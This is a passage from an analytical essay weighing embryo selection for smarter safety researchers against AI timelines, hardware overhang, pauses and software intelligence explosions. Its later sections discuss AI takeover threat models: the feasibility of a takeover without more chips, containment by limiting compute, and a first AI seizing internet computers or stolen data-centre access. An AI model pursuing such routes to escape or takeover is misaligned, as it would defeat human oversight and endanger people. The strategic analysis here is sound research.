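In a brief, sceptical note in his 2026 paper, Bostrom observes that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, although they seem to want superintelligence eventually, after what would presumably be a very long delay. He describes the team in their plan as "genetically engineered supergeniuses". Elsewhere in the paper he warns that a tightly enforced worldwide ban could become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere else. That would defeat their plan as well as his, since the enhanced people might be ready to go ahead but find that the treaty, or the public,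 no longer allowed it.

His paper also considers how a halt would affect people who are alive now. About 170,000 people die every day, so more than 1.5 billion would die during a 25-year ban at the present rate, many of them from conditions that a successful superintelligence might have cured. Bostrom's 2014 argument for enhancement left those deaths out because it took the impersonal perspective. In 2026 he can therefore reject a long halt without giving up his earlier view that smarter people would make the transition safer. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that a ban is justified despite the deaths, because they regard catastrophe as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. Someone who puts that risk at 10% would need a much stronger reason to wait for a new generation.

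## Embryo selection: how large the gains are and how soon they arrive

Whether a new generation is worth waiting for depends on how much smarter its members would be and when they would be old enough to help. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) is FHI's main attempt to estimate both. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that embryo selection by itself would probably have significant but not drastic effects over the next fifty years. Eggs and sperm grown from stem cells could make the effects very large.

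Embryo selection starts with ordinary in vitro fertilization (IVF). A clinic fertilizes several eggs, takes a few cells from each embryo and reads their DNA. Software then computes a polygenic score for each embryo by adding up the small estimated effects of thousands of genetic variants, and the parents have the embryo with the highest score implanted. The couple could have had the same child without selection, because nobody changes the embryo's DNA.

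### The best of ten

Embryos from one couple differ because each inherits a different random half of each parent's genes. Their genetic potential for IQ roughly follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. If the best of *n* embryos lies, on average, E(*n*) standard deviations above the mean, the expected gain over picking one at random is E(*n*) × σ, where σ is the standard deviation among the embryos. For two embryos, E(*n*) is 1/√π, or about 0.56. For larger batches, a computer can calculate it or estimate it by simulation.

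Shulman and Bostrom set σ at 7.5 IQ points. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 in the whole population, which is a variance of 225. If common genetic variants account for half of that, and half of the genetic variance remains among siblings, the variance among embryos is 56.25, and its square root is 7.5. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper, describes 7.5 as a conservative choice from a range of 7 to 11. These are the paper's results, with an extra row for five embryos, a typical yield from one IVF cycle:

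| Embryos to choose from | E(*n*) | Expected gain in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 |

Returns diminish quickly. Selecting from 100 embryos instead of 10 adds about 7 points, and the next 900 embryos add only 5.5, because each new embryo is less likely than the last to beat the best one so far.

### What imperfect prediction leaves

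The table's figures are for a score that captures everything common variants contribute, but real scores miss much of it. If half of the population's variance in IQ lies within families, siblings' actual IQs have a standard deviation of about 10.6 points. The gain from a real score is E(*n*) × 10.6 × *r*, where *r* is the correlation between score and IQ among siblings and *r*² is the share of the siblings' variance that the score explains. Shulman and Bostrom's figures correspond to a share of one half.

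If the score instead explains one eighth of the variance, *r* is about 0.35, and the gain from choosing the best of ten embryos falls from 11.5 points to 5.8. Cutting the explained variance by three quarters only halves the gain, so even a fairly poor score can be of some use to parents.

The early scores were poor. The independent researcher Gwern, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, calculated that using the best score of 2016 to choose among ten embryos would gain about 3 points. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), Karavani and colleagues reached nearly the same answer in *Cell* in 2019, with gains of about 2.5 points for five embryos and 3 for ten.

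Better data can raise these figures only up to a ceiling, and people disagree about where it is. Gwern put it at 9 points for the best of ten, because he thought common variants explained about a third of the variance in existing IQ scores. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critical essay, puts it at 6 points. The polygenic scores available when it was written explained only 4.9% of the variance in IQ, which would give about 3.6 points by the formula above.

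Some scores partly measure social background, which is one reason to expect them to predict less well within a family. Too few people had both given DNA and taken an intelligence test, so researchers often used years of schooling instead. Merchant, a historian whom UC Davis interviewed, argues that scores built this way pick up links between people's DNA and their childhood circumstances. A couple's embryos would all grow up in the same home, so that part of the score can't help the couple choose between them.

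Siblings share a home but inherit different genes, so comparing them can test this objection. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) did so for a new score, using 4,642 pairs of siblings from UK Biobank, a large British medical database, and 736 pairs from a second study. About 88% of the score's apparent effect remained when siblings were compared. After a correction for errors in the siblings' short tests, the score's association with underlying ability was about 0.45. If we treat that as *r*, the gain is about 7.3 points for the best of ten embryos and 5.6 for the best of five. The effect was about a third smaller in African Americans, which would reduce the gain from ten embryos to about 5 points.

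A company now advertises something similar. In September 2026 Nucleus Genomics, a New York start-up, announced a model that could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". The 14 points are the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores in a batch of ten embryos. Parents who didn't use the test would presumably pick at random and get an average score in expectation, so the relevant gain is half of that. The company's white paper gives about 7 points for ten embryos and about 5 for five.

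These figures are consistent with one another and with the sibling study. Nucleus reports that its score explains about 19% of the variance in siblings' underlying ability, and putting that into the formula gives 7.1 points. But the two results are not fully independent, since both rely heavily on UK Biobank siblings and both correct for noisy tests. The correction is reasonable in principle, because an unreliable test makes any predictor look worse than it is, but if the correction is too large, the gains are smaller than these figures suggest.

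The advertising industry's own watchdog, the National Advertising Division, recommended that Nucleus stop implying that it can accurately determine which embryo will be the smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal. Both sides could be right about the evidence, because with two embryos and a score that explains 19% of the variance, the higher-scoring embryo would turn out to be the smarter one about 64% of the time. That is enough to raise intelligence on average, but not enough to tell a couple with confidence which child will be smarter.

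NDTV's *Want A Tall, Smart Child?* puts the benefit at "perhaps a few IQ points". It notes that the scores come from people now in their fifties and sixties, who grew up with different schools, food and technology. The same variants might matter less, or differently, for a child born in 2027.

### From the best embryo to an actual child

All of these gains assume that the best embryo becomes a baby, but many embryos fail to implant, are miscarried or don't survive freezing. When Gwern modeled two groups of IVF patients with these losses and realistic numbers of eggs, the expected gain with 2016 scores dropped to 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other.

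More accurate scores don't remove the problem. Suppose each embryo has an even chance of becoming a baby, whatever its score, and the clinic transfers them in order of score until one does. With the accuracy Nucleus claims, the average gain from five embryos falls from 5.4 points to about 3.1. With ten it falls less, from 7.1 to about 5.2, because the second-best of ten is still quite good.

Parents also care about traits other than intelligence. In CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing*, a woman who spent about $10,000 on Nucleus's screening said she mainly wanted a healthy baby. If a couple ranks embryos on many traits at once, and that ranking has a correlation of 0.5 with the intelligence score, they get only half the gain in intelligence they would get by selecting on that score alone. Selecting on many traits is probably better for the child, but it makes embryo selection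 a weaker way to produce brilliant safety researchers.

A gain of a few points in a group's average IQ can still greatly increase the proportion with very high scores. About 1 person in 740 has an IQ above 145. If selection raised a group's average from 100 to 107 without changing its spread, about 1 in 177 would, more than four times as many. For 10,000 selected children a year, that means roughly 43 more with IQs above 145. But the United States has about 3.6 million births a year, and nearly 5,000 of those children will have IQs that high without selection, so the programme would increase the national total by less than 1%.

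City News Service's *Super babies?* describes the current customers as mostly Silicon Valley executives, investors and entrepreneurs. Their children may be more likely than most to reach a high threshold even without selection, in which case a given shift would produce more exceptional people per child than in an average group. However, there were only hundreds of selected children worldwide in 2025, and nobody knows how many of them will want to work on AI safety.

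### Many generations in a dish

Simple selection is limited by what one couple's genes can produce in one try. Iterated embryo selection would remove this limit by breeding several generations in the laboratory before anyone is born. Shulman described it in its current form in 2009, and his paper with Bostrom developed it. A laboratory would:

1. Read the DNA of a number of embryos and select those with the highest scores.
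2. Take stem cells from those embryos and turn them into sperm and eggs, in six months or less.
3. Cross the new sperm and eggs to produce more embryos.
4. Repeat until large genetic changes have built up.

If every round picked the best of ten and added the full 11.5 points, ten rounds would add 115 points in about five years. With the accuracy Nucleus claims, the same calculation gives about 71 points. Both figures are too high, because selection gradually uses up the useful variation in the starting cells. The Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopedia entry *Iterated embryo selection* gives a more cautious estimate of the theoretical gain, several standard deviations.

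Such numbers are hard to interpret. IQ compares people with the rest of the population, and tests cannot reliably separate one extraordinary score from another. An IQ of 200 is best read as meaning that a person's intelligence would be far outside ordinary experience, and even that assumes that genetic effects keep adding up beyond the measured range.

Iterated selection would be strong enough to matter for AI, which simple selection probably isn't. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) suggested that, apart from brain emulation, it might be the only form of intelligence enhancement powerful enough to change the odds of getting safe AI first. MIRI could not say whether it would raise or lower those odds, since smarter people might also bring unsafe AI sooner.

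Biologists have reproduced the full development of mouse eggs and sperm in the laboratory, but nobody has announced a human birth from lab-grown eggs or sperm. Conception, a start-up backed by OpenAI's Sam Altman, is trying to make human eggs from blood cells. *Methods for strong human germline engineering*, a supporter's list of research needs, includes better ways to culture ovarian follicles (the structures in which eggs mature), closer study of the chemical marks that control genes in early embryos, and animal tests to check that the offspring are healthy.

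Even if one generation proved safe, ten might not be, because a small fault in how the laboratory resets those chemical marks could be harmless once but serious after ten repetitions. The scores also become less reliable with each generation. Most variants in a polygenic score are only markers that tend to be inherited along with the variants that matter, and each generation breaks some of those links. Gwern thinks this is no problem for ordinary selection, because researchers will keep updating the scores with new data from people. In iterated selection, nobody grows up between rounds, so there are no such data.

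Parents might not want the result either. Shulman and Bostrom note that a laboratory would need either many donors or some way to breed out harmful recessive genes, so the children would be less related to the people raising them and more related to one another. But a laboratory could spread the cost of a set of embryos over many families. Gwern tentatively guesses that cost at $1 million to $100 million.

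Lab-grown eggs would be useful even with only one round of selection. A couple could choose from 100 of their own embryos instead of five, and the best would be about 11.7 points above average if selection were as accurate as Nucleus claims. The child would be fully theirs, and losses during IVF would matter much less because the next few choices would be nearly as good. This seems the most plausible route to larger gains in the next couple of decades.

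Gene editing could in theory go further by changing the DNA directly, but this is difficult because intelligence depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects. Gwern estimates that a good variant adds perhaps 0.2 points, that a clinic might safely make about five edits, and that as few as one in ten would hit the variant that causes the effect. The expected gain is 5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or a tenth of a point. A 15-point gain would take 75 correct edits, or about 750 at that hit rate. In 2019 researchers made about 2,600 edits in a single cell, so making that many edits may be possible, but this doesn't show that they could be made safely in an embryo. Gwern now regards his 2016 analysis in *Embryo Editing* as obsolete and refers readers to work by Visscher and colleagues (2025) on editing many genes at once.

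### What could slow adoption

In 2016, *Choose the best of your virtual children* predicted that a model able to forecast IQ accurately from an embryo's genome would probably arrive within five to ten years. No model is that accurate yet, but the first baby whose parents had used polygenic selection was born in mid-2020. Several American companies now sell the service, though it is less certain that its use will become widespread.

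Public opinion is currently unfavourable. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Iterated embryo selection* cites surveys in which 13% to 28% of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom reply that approval of IVF was similarly low before Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was born in 1978, and then rose dramatically. The comparison is only partly convincing, because IVF gave children to couples who could not otherwise have them. Most users of selection for intelligence would get a slightly different child, with a benefit that nobody can see for years.

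Laws and medical opinion are further barriers. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* reports that Britain, Germany and France ban polygenic selection, though with loopholes. The United States permits it, but the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that it was unproven and that doctors should not yet use it. Critics also fear a society divided into genetic haves and have-nots. They have some reason to, since a full cycle costs between $50,000 and $200,000, according to City News Service. A government that wanted more capable safety researchers quickly could subsidize embryo selection, but it would have to defend the policy to a mostly disapproving public.

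Another worry is that selecting for intelligence could also select for something harmful. The researchers who wrote for NDTV warn that choosing embryos for educational success might raise the risk of bipolar disorder. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* found no evidence of substantial harmful side effects, and found lower risks of some diseases. That is reassuring for modest selection among siblings, but it is little evidence about embryos produced by ten rounds of selection.

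Even with cheap tests and permissive laws, most people who wanted embryo selection would have to go through IVF they didn't otherwise need. Collecting eggs is unpleasant and carries some medical risk. Gwern doubts that more than about 10% of Americans could ever use simple selection. He also found that in 2016 it was barely worth paying for among couples already having IVF. A couple lost about $360 at the lowest estimate of an IQ point's value and gained about $6,200 at the highest.

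### A generation against AI forecasts

A couple who selected an embryo at the end of 2026 would have a child in the second half of 2027. That child would be old enough to do research, at 20 to 30, between about 2047 and 2057. The oldest children from polygenic selection are only a few years older and will turn 25 in about 2045.

Iterated selection takes longer. Successive versions of the Forum's entry give 2033 and 2036 as the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, for the first birth from lab-grown eggs or sperm. If laboratories could begin the full repeated process in 2036, which is optimistic, ten rounds would finish in 2041, the children would be born in 2042, and they would reach research age between 2062 and 2072. Doing four rounds instead of ten would save only three years. AI might help biologists develop the method sooner, but the children would still need 20 to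 30 years to reach research age.

Forecasts for AI differ by decades. At the early end, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimates that the length of task AI systems can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. In March 2026, METR, an organization that measures this, tested a leading model and found that it could complete tasks of at least 16 hours about half the time. If the trend held, seven more doublings would bring that to roughly 2,000 hours, a person's working year, in the second half of 2028. This extrapolation is not the AI Futures Project's forecast for AGI, and METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

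In July 2026 the Metaculus community expected the first general AI system in October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of experts and skilled forecasters ("superforecasters"), gives one of the later forecasts. Its demanding definition requires AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100. If it arrives by then, the median date is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

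| Forecast or trend | Date | Age of a child born in late 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Task length reaches a working year, if the trend holds | Late 2028 | 1 |
| Metaculus, first general AI | October 2032 | 5 |
| Superforecasters, if AGI comes by 2100 | 2047 | 19 or 20 |
| Experts, if AGI comes by 2100 | 2050 | 22 or 23 |

On the first two rows, embryo selection is useless without a decades-long halt to AI, but on the last two it has a real chance of being useful. Combining the experts' 80% with their conditional median gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and so about a 60% chance that it comes later or not this century. This rough estimate may overstate embryo selection's chances. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote in another 2026 report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially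 underestimating progress.

The children who could arrive in time would have IQs only a few points higher than their likely siblings. Iterated selection might produce people capable enough to change the outcome, but AGI would have to arrive no earlier than the 2060s. If the Metaculus date is right, waiting for these people would mean stopping AI development for at least thirty years, and longer if they needed time to do the research.

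## Hardware overhang and the case for earlier AI

A thirty-year halt to AI development, long enough for genetically enhanced children to grow up, would also give computers thirty years to improve. Whoever built the first advanced AI afterwards might be able to run thousands of copies of it straight away. This hardware overhang is the basis of an argument that AI would be safer if it arrived early.

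Shulman and Sandberg presented the argument in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010) at a conference in Munich. Shulman was working for the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) at the time, so the idea is only partly FHI's.

### When software arrives last

The Institute's researchers began with a popular forecast. In Sandberg's version, from *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), computers as powerful as a human brain become cheap by about 2040, human-level AI follows within thirty years, and an intelligence explosion comes after that. Critics usually attack the second step, because people can own a powerful computer without knowing how to program a mind.

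Shulman and Sandberg partly agreed with the critics. Better hardware had clearly helped with chess, computer vision and the use of large datasets, but software improvements often seemed to produce bigger jumps. Since 1970 computing capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without a comparable gain in machine intelligence. They suspected that progress in AI depended on rare insights that have to come one after another, in which case adding researchers would hardly speed it up. Yudkowsky later expected safety research to depend on such a sequence of insights, but not the development of unsafe AI.

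As with brain emulation, the chance of a sudden transition depends on which requirement is met last. If hardware is last, the first human-level AI will need nearly all the computing power its makers can afford. They can't run many more copies until they get more computers, so at first the intelligence explosion can go no faster than hardware improves. If software is last, computers will have kept improving in the meantime, and the makers can run many copies, or faster ones, as soon as the program works.

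Suppose computing power per dollar doubles every two years and the software arrives twenty years after the hardware is good enough. That is ten doublings, so the same budget would then buy 1,024 times the computing power that one system needs. After a thirty-year delay, it would buy about 33,000 times as much as one system needs.

If the hardware is good enough in 2040 and the software is ready too, a project can run one copy in 2040 and 1,024 copies by 2060. If the software arrives in 2060, the project can run 1,024 copies at once. The number of copies in 2060 is the same, but in the first case people have had twenty years to study the system while there were few of them. (This leaves out any help that the early AI gives to chip designers.)

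Sandberg concluded that it is hard to argue coherently for an AI transition that is both late and smooth. A late transition would surprise most societies and leave little time to make the systems docile. The first team to succeed would also gain a large advantage, which would tempt every team to neglect safety.

This reasoning contains a tension. If adding people hardly speeds up AI research, adding a thousand copies of a human-level researcher may not speed it up much either. Faster copies would also have to wait for experiments, just as fast emulations would. The overhang could still be dangerous, because a thousand tireless workers can do a lot of harm through work that is easier to divide, such as breaking into computers.

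### Hurrying software or slowing hardware

Sandberg offered several policy ideas but clearly doubted most of them. Society could maintain institutions ready for an unexpected breakthrough, but few people would pay for protection against something that seemed unlikely. Governments could slow the improvement of computers, though he wondered who would want that. Researchers could try to remove the software obstacles sooner, but if that were easy, somebody would probably have done it already.

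He also suggested hurrying brain emulation, which might be limited by hardware. He thought that if emulation research produced insights that led to AI, this would be relatively good in this scenario, because the AI would arrive while hardware was still scarce. Bostrom later treated the same spillover as one of the main dangers of emulation research.

The case for hurrying software is weaker for small changes than for large ones. In the twenty-year example, getting the software two years sooner reduces the overhang from 1,024 copies to 512, which is still enormous, and leaves two years less to work on the control problem. To reduce the overhang to ten copies, the software would have to arrive more than thirteen years sooner. Slowing hardware progress would reduce the overhang more than a two-year speedup in software. If computing power per dollar doubled every three years instead of two, the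 overhang after twenty years would be about 100 copies.

### Bostrom's verdict on faster computers

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom tentatively concluded that, from the impersonal perspective, people should not welcome faster progress in hardware. *Superintelligence 27* summarizes his reasons. The simplest is that better computers bring machine intelligence sooner, leaving less time to prepare.

Cheap computing can also make up for a lack of understanding. A programmer with a vast computer might find a working design through evolutionary search, while one with a modest computer would have to understand how to design the system. Bostrom expected systems built by brute force to be harder to control. Building them would also require less skill, so more people could do it.

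Bostrom's other objection to rapid hardware progress is that it can create an overhang. When hardware improves quickly, programmers spend less time exploring what each generation of computers can do. By the time they find the right program for AI, computers are more likely to be much more powerful than the program needs. The takeoff would then be faster and leave less time to correct mistakes. Limiting an AI's access to computers would also be less effective at containing it, since it could do more with each one. Small projects could also compete more easily with large ones, and Bostrom thought the large ones might be more careful.

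The timing and overhang objections to faster hardware apply mostly in different situations. If hardware is the bottleneck for AI, faster hardware progress brings AI sooner but creates little overhang. If software is the bottleneck, faster hardware progress adds to the overhang but has less effect on when AI arrives. Bostrom's verdict is therefore fairly robust, because faster hardware seems harmful in either case.

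He thought a fast takeoff could help by making a singleton more likely, since a singleton could prevent later conflict. He also thought earlier superintelligence would be valuable if the other existential risks were very high. Kenzi Amodei, whose objections appear in *Superintelligence 27*, argued that they might be. We can see about 10²² stars and no sign of any civilization spreading among them, so something must stop nearly all stars from producing one that does. If that obstacle is still ahead of humanity, it is probably some catastrophe other than a superintelligence taking over the universe, because astronomers would be able to see the results of a takeover. But the obstacle could just as well be in the past, for instance at the origin of life, and the argument doesn't include an estimate of yearly risk to compare with the benefits of delay.

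Bostrom doubted that anyone had much influence over the pace of hardware progress. He still thought it useful to know whether faster or slower progress would be better, in case somebody found a way to influence it.

### Scarce chips and a large fleet

So far, modern AI looks more like the case in which hardware is the constraint. The research organization Epoch AI reports in *Trends in AI* (2026) that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval of four to six). Computing power per dollar has grown by only 49% a year since 2023, while the cost of training has grown about 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying 1.49 by 3.5 gives about 5.2, close to the fivefold growth in computing power, so most of that growth has come from higher spending.

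Developers who raise their spending that fast do not have a large stock of unused computers. By Shulman and Sandberg's reasoning, an AI that arrives under these conditions should start slowly. But in 2010 they considered only the computing power needed to run an AI. Today's developers first have to train one, which takes far more computing power than running a single copy, and they can then use the same computers to run many copies.

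The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If a run of that size lasts 100 days, the computers perform about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. Suppose one copy of the finished model uses 2 × 10¹³ operations a second, enough for perhaps fifty words or parts of words. The same computers could run about 2.9 million copies, or around 300,000 if they were only a tenth as efficient at running the model as at training it. Both figures far exceed the overhang in the twenty-year example, even though the software wasn't late.

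A copy of a chatbot is not equivalent to a human-level worker, and systems that reason at length use much more computing power on each task. If a hard task needs as much computing power as a thousand copies, the fleet can work on only 300 to 2,900 such tasks at a time. Even so, an early AI is unlikely to stay rare for long.

A developer could also divert computers from other uses. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, counts such computers as part of the overhang in its guide *Hardware overhang*. Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that companies had sold chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, by the end of 2025. Perhaps 12 to 16 million were in operation. OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million, and the five best-equipped developers together probably had less than half of the total.

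If OpenAI controlled every working AI chip in the world, it would have seven to nine times as much computing power as before. That reserve is substantial but would be expensive to rent, and it is shrinking. Epoch AI calculates that if the two leading companies started with 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadrupled theirs each year while the world's tripled, they would hold about 80% within five years. Their computing power could then grow no faster than the industry produced chips. Spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

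Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, quoted in the blog post *Moore's law*, worried about another source of hardware. He pointed out that the first AI would have a whole internet of computers to take over. Most of those machines would be poor substitutes for a data centre because the connections between them are slow, but stolen access to data centres would be more useful.

### What builds up during a pause

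People now use the overhang argument mainly against proposals to pause AI. If a pause stops large training runs while chips and algorithms improve, developers could make several years' progress in a few months when it ends. Safety researchers would have had no intermediate systems to study, and the public would have had no time to get used to them. (Pauses have other drawbacks, but they depend more on when the pause starts.)

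*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an essay about this debate, argues that people use the same words for different claims. One is that an overhang would make a pause harmful on balance. Another, which is much easier to defend, is only that an overhang would make a pause less helpful than it looks.

How much the overhang matters depends on which inputs to AI keep growing, and algorithms may matter as much as chips. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates of how quickly better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Epoch AI estimates that the requirement halves every eight months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates a fourfold improvement each year, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate a threefold one.

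Suppose that training runs normally grow fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, for a combined gain of 15 times a year. Suppose also that the world's AI chips would go on tripling each year if governments allowed it. After a three-year pause in large training runs, the available jump would be:

| What continues during the pause | More computing power per run | Gain from algorithms | Combined jump | Equivalent progress at the old rate |
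|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip growth and algorithm research | 27 times | 27 times | 729 times | 2.4 years |
| Algorithm research only | None | 27 times | 27 times | 1.2 years |
| Chip growth only | 27 times | None | 27 times | 1.2 years |
| Cheaper chips, with the same budget per run | 3.3 times | None | 3.3 times | 0.4 years |
| None of these | None | None | None | None |

In the first row, the pause delays AI by only about seven months once developers catch up, and they could catch up abruptly. Someone who values a gradual transition could reasonably prefer no pause. In the second and third rows, the net delay is 1.8 years, with a smaller jump at the end. A pause that also limited chip production and stopped algorithm research would produce no overhang but would be much harder to enforce. *We're not ready*, an essay on pausing, presents a worldwide pause that covers building more hardware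 as the ideal, but expresses less certainty about whether a partial pause would be good.

The algorithm figures are the least certain part of the table. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the computing power needed to match an existing ability level falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Using 16 in the second row would raise the jump from 1.2 to 1.9 years of progress. A critic in the discussion of that estimate thought it was too high, but that a factor of 3 was too low. Matching a known system is probably easier than building a better one, since developers can learn from the first system's answers. MIRI's range may therefore be weak evidence about progress at the frontier.

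Estimates of chip progress also vary. In a comment on the essay about overhang risk, one reader imagined three new generations of graphics chips during a three-year pause, each four times better than the last, so that a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much computing power. At the rate Epoch AI has measured since 2023, it would buy only 3.3 times as much after three years.

The available jump would take time after the pause ended. Training takes months, and Epoch AI finds that the largest data centres take about two years to build. If companies had stopped building them during the pause, regulators would get some warning before the biggest new training runs. But companies that had kept building them to run existing models could start those runs almost at once.

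AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* asks whether a developer that resumes larger training runs after a pause would catch up to where it would have been without the pause, or just continue at its old pace. The answer also determines whether a leading company that paused alone would lose its lead. As one test, it proposes imagining a 2018 training run as large as GPT-4's and asking how much weaker than GPT-4 the resulting model would have been. If it would have been far weaker, the intervening research mattered a great deal, and a pause that stopped such research would leave less of an overhang.

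### Delays in other technologies

Other technologies provide little evidence of this kind of jump. For *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases in which something external, such as a war or a ban, stopped progress on a technology while its main input kept improving, and growth then returned to the old trend.

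The closest match was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, and the record rose little until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. A jet-powered car then broke the record, and two years of very fast progress followed. The record still didn't quite reach the earlier trend, and progress soon paused again. Few people had spent much money on the record, so a more valuable technology might have caught up sooner. A later discussion of the study suggested the US Navy between the world wars as another partial match, but found no similar pattern in the other great powers' navies.

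The graph for optical cables looked more like an overhang, with a pause followed by a rapid return to trend. But the pause happened because the next design needed three technical advances at once, so it isn't evidence of what would happen after a ban. AI Impacts also considered Prohibition in the United States but found no comparable data on the cost of making alcohol. People drank less after Prohibition ended than before it began, which is weak evidence about production methods.

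AI Impacts suggests several reasons why catch-up growth is rare. Temporary restrictions often become permanent, or end only when other rules replace them. After a 1974 halt to recombinant DNA experiments, scientists resumed the work under strict guidelines. A ban also makes a field less attractive to investors and students. Finally, AI developers buy a large share of advanced chips, so a pause would probably slow the improvement of chips too.

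The last reason is the most relevant to current AI, but a commenter replying to AI Impacts argued that computing power would keep getting cheaper whether or not governments paused frontier AI. That seems right if companies can still sell today's AI systems, because running those systems takes chips. A ban that also shut down existing products would reduce demand for chips much more.

The historical evidence counts against treating a full catch-up as the default, as AI Impacts also concludes, but it doesn't rule one out. Governments have hardly ever banned a valuable technology completely and later lifted the ban, with the technology's main input improving in the meantime, so the lack of a good example is not very surprising.

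### A takeoff without more chips

Shulman and Sandberg expected scarce hardware to slow the first stage of an intelligence explosion. In 2025 and 2026, researchers have been debating whether it would. If AI systems can take over improving AI software, they might make rapid progress on existing computers.

*Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, describes such an explosion as plausible once AI can do all AI research, even if the amount of hardware stays constant. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models how better software lets the same chips do more research, which improves the software again. In the model, *r* is the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates only if *r* is greater than 1. It is lower when good ideas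 quickly become harder to find, or when researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts.

Small differences in *r* matter a great deal. Suppose that the first doubling takes six months, that research effort rises in proportion to software quality, and that software is far from any physical limit. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before:

| *r* | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
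|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 20 months |
| 1 | 100% | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 135% | 27 years |

Forethought expects progress to slow as software approaches its limits, so even a high value of *r* would not produce endless acceleration. But ten doublings would be a thousandfold improvement, as large as the hardware overhang if software arrives twenty years late.

Ryan Greenblatt and Alex Mallen ask more broadly whether a developer could build AI capable of taking over without first using AI to increase chip production more than tenfold above the existing trend. Assuming that AI surpasses top human experts before 2040, they think this is about 75% likely to be feasible and about 60% likely to happen. It could happen through a software explosion or through an ordinary overhang, in which a developer buys up existing chips or gets factories to switch from phone chips to AI chips. When they wrote, AI accounted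 for only about 15% of the most advanced production at the chipmaker TSMC, so a complete switch would have increased the supply nearly sevenfold.

In their view, the transition would be safer if it required many more chips. New chip factories take a long time to build, and a rush to build them would show the world that AI was becoming extremely powerful. The developer would also depend on other countries and companies, including ASML, the Dutch firm that makes essential chipmaking machines, and they could demand a say in what happened.

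In the discussion of the post, a sceptic argued that hardware, algorithms and spending have always grown together, and saw no reason why algorithms would start to grow much faster than the other two. A respondent put the chance that a software-only explosion is feasible at roughly 50%. The respondent guessed, after asking people, that AI researchers with a tenth of the computing power would work about 2.5 times more slowly. Under the respondent's formula, a hundredfold increase in research labour on the same chips would make research only about 16 times faster, which severely limits the benefit from extra researchers but still allows very rapid progress.

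The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more general objection. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues that ideas usually get harder to find as a field advances. Between 1971 and 2014, for example, the productivity of semiconductor research fell to an eighteenth of its earlier level, and chips kept improving only because companies spent far more on research. He concludes that predictions of sustained acceleration need much stronger evidence than their supporters have offered. But *r* already includes falling productivity, which rules out acceleration only if it outweighs the growth in research effort. AI could make that effort grow much faster than the number of human researchers ever did.

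The available data can't settle this. In a November 2025 Epoch AI article on AI software progress, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill say they think the debate rests on shakier data than most people realize, and they call for experiments. In July 2026 Phil Trammell argued that even millions of automated researchers might make limited progress, because somebody has to divide up their work and combine the results. His argument resembles Shulman and Sandberg's point that adding researchers may hardly speed up AI. Epoch AI has found that contributors to OpenAI's Codex merged very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. AI probably caused some of that increase, but faster coding speeds up only part of the research process.

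If a software-only explosion is possible, building AI early doesn't ensure a gradual takeoff, and hurrying gives up preparation time for a much less certain benefit. If it isn't possible, scarce chips can still slow a takeoff, as Shulman and Sandberg expected. But developers already train close to the limit of what they can afford, so even then hurrying would avoid less overhang than it seemed it would in 2010.

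## How much delay is worth when all future generations count

Hurrying AI leaves less time for work on the control problem, but waiting has drawbacks too. From the impersonal perspective, the most obvious is the loss of all the people who could have lived if a good future had started sooner. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated their number and concluded that, though enormous, it hardly matters compared with even a small change in the chance of extinction.

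### Ten trillion lives a second

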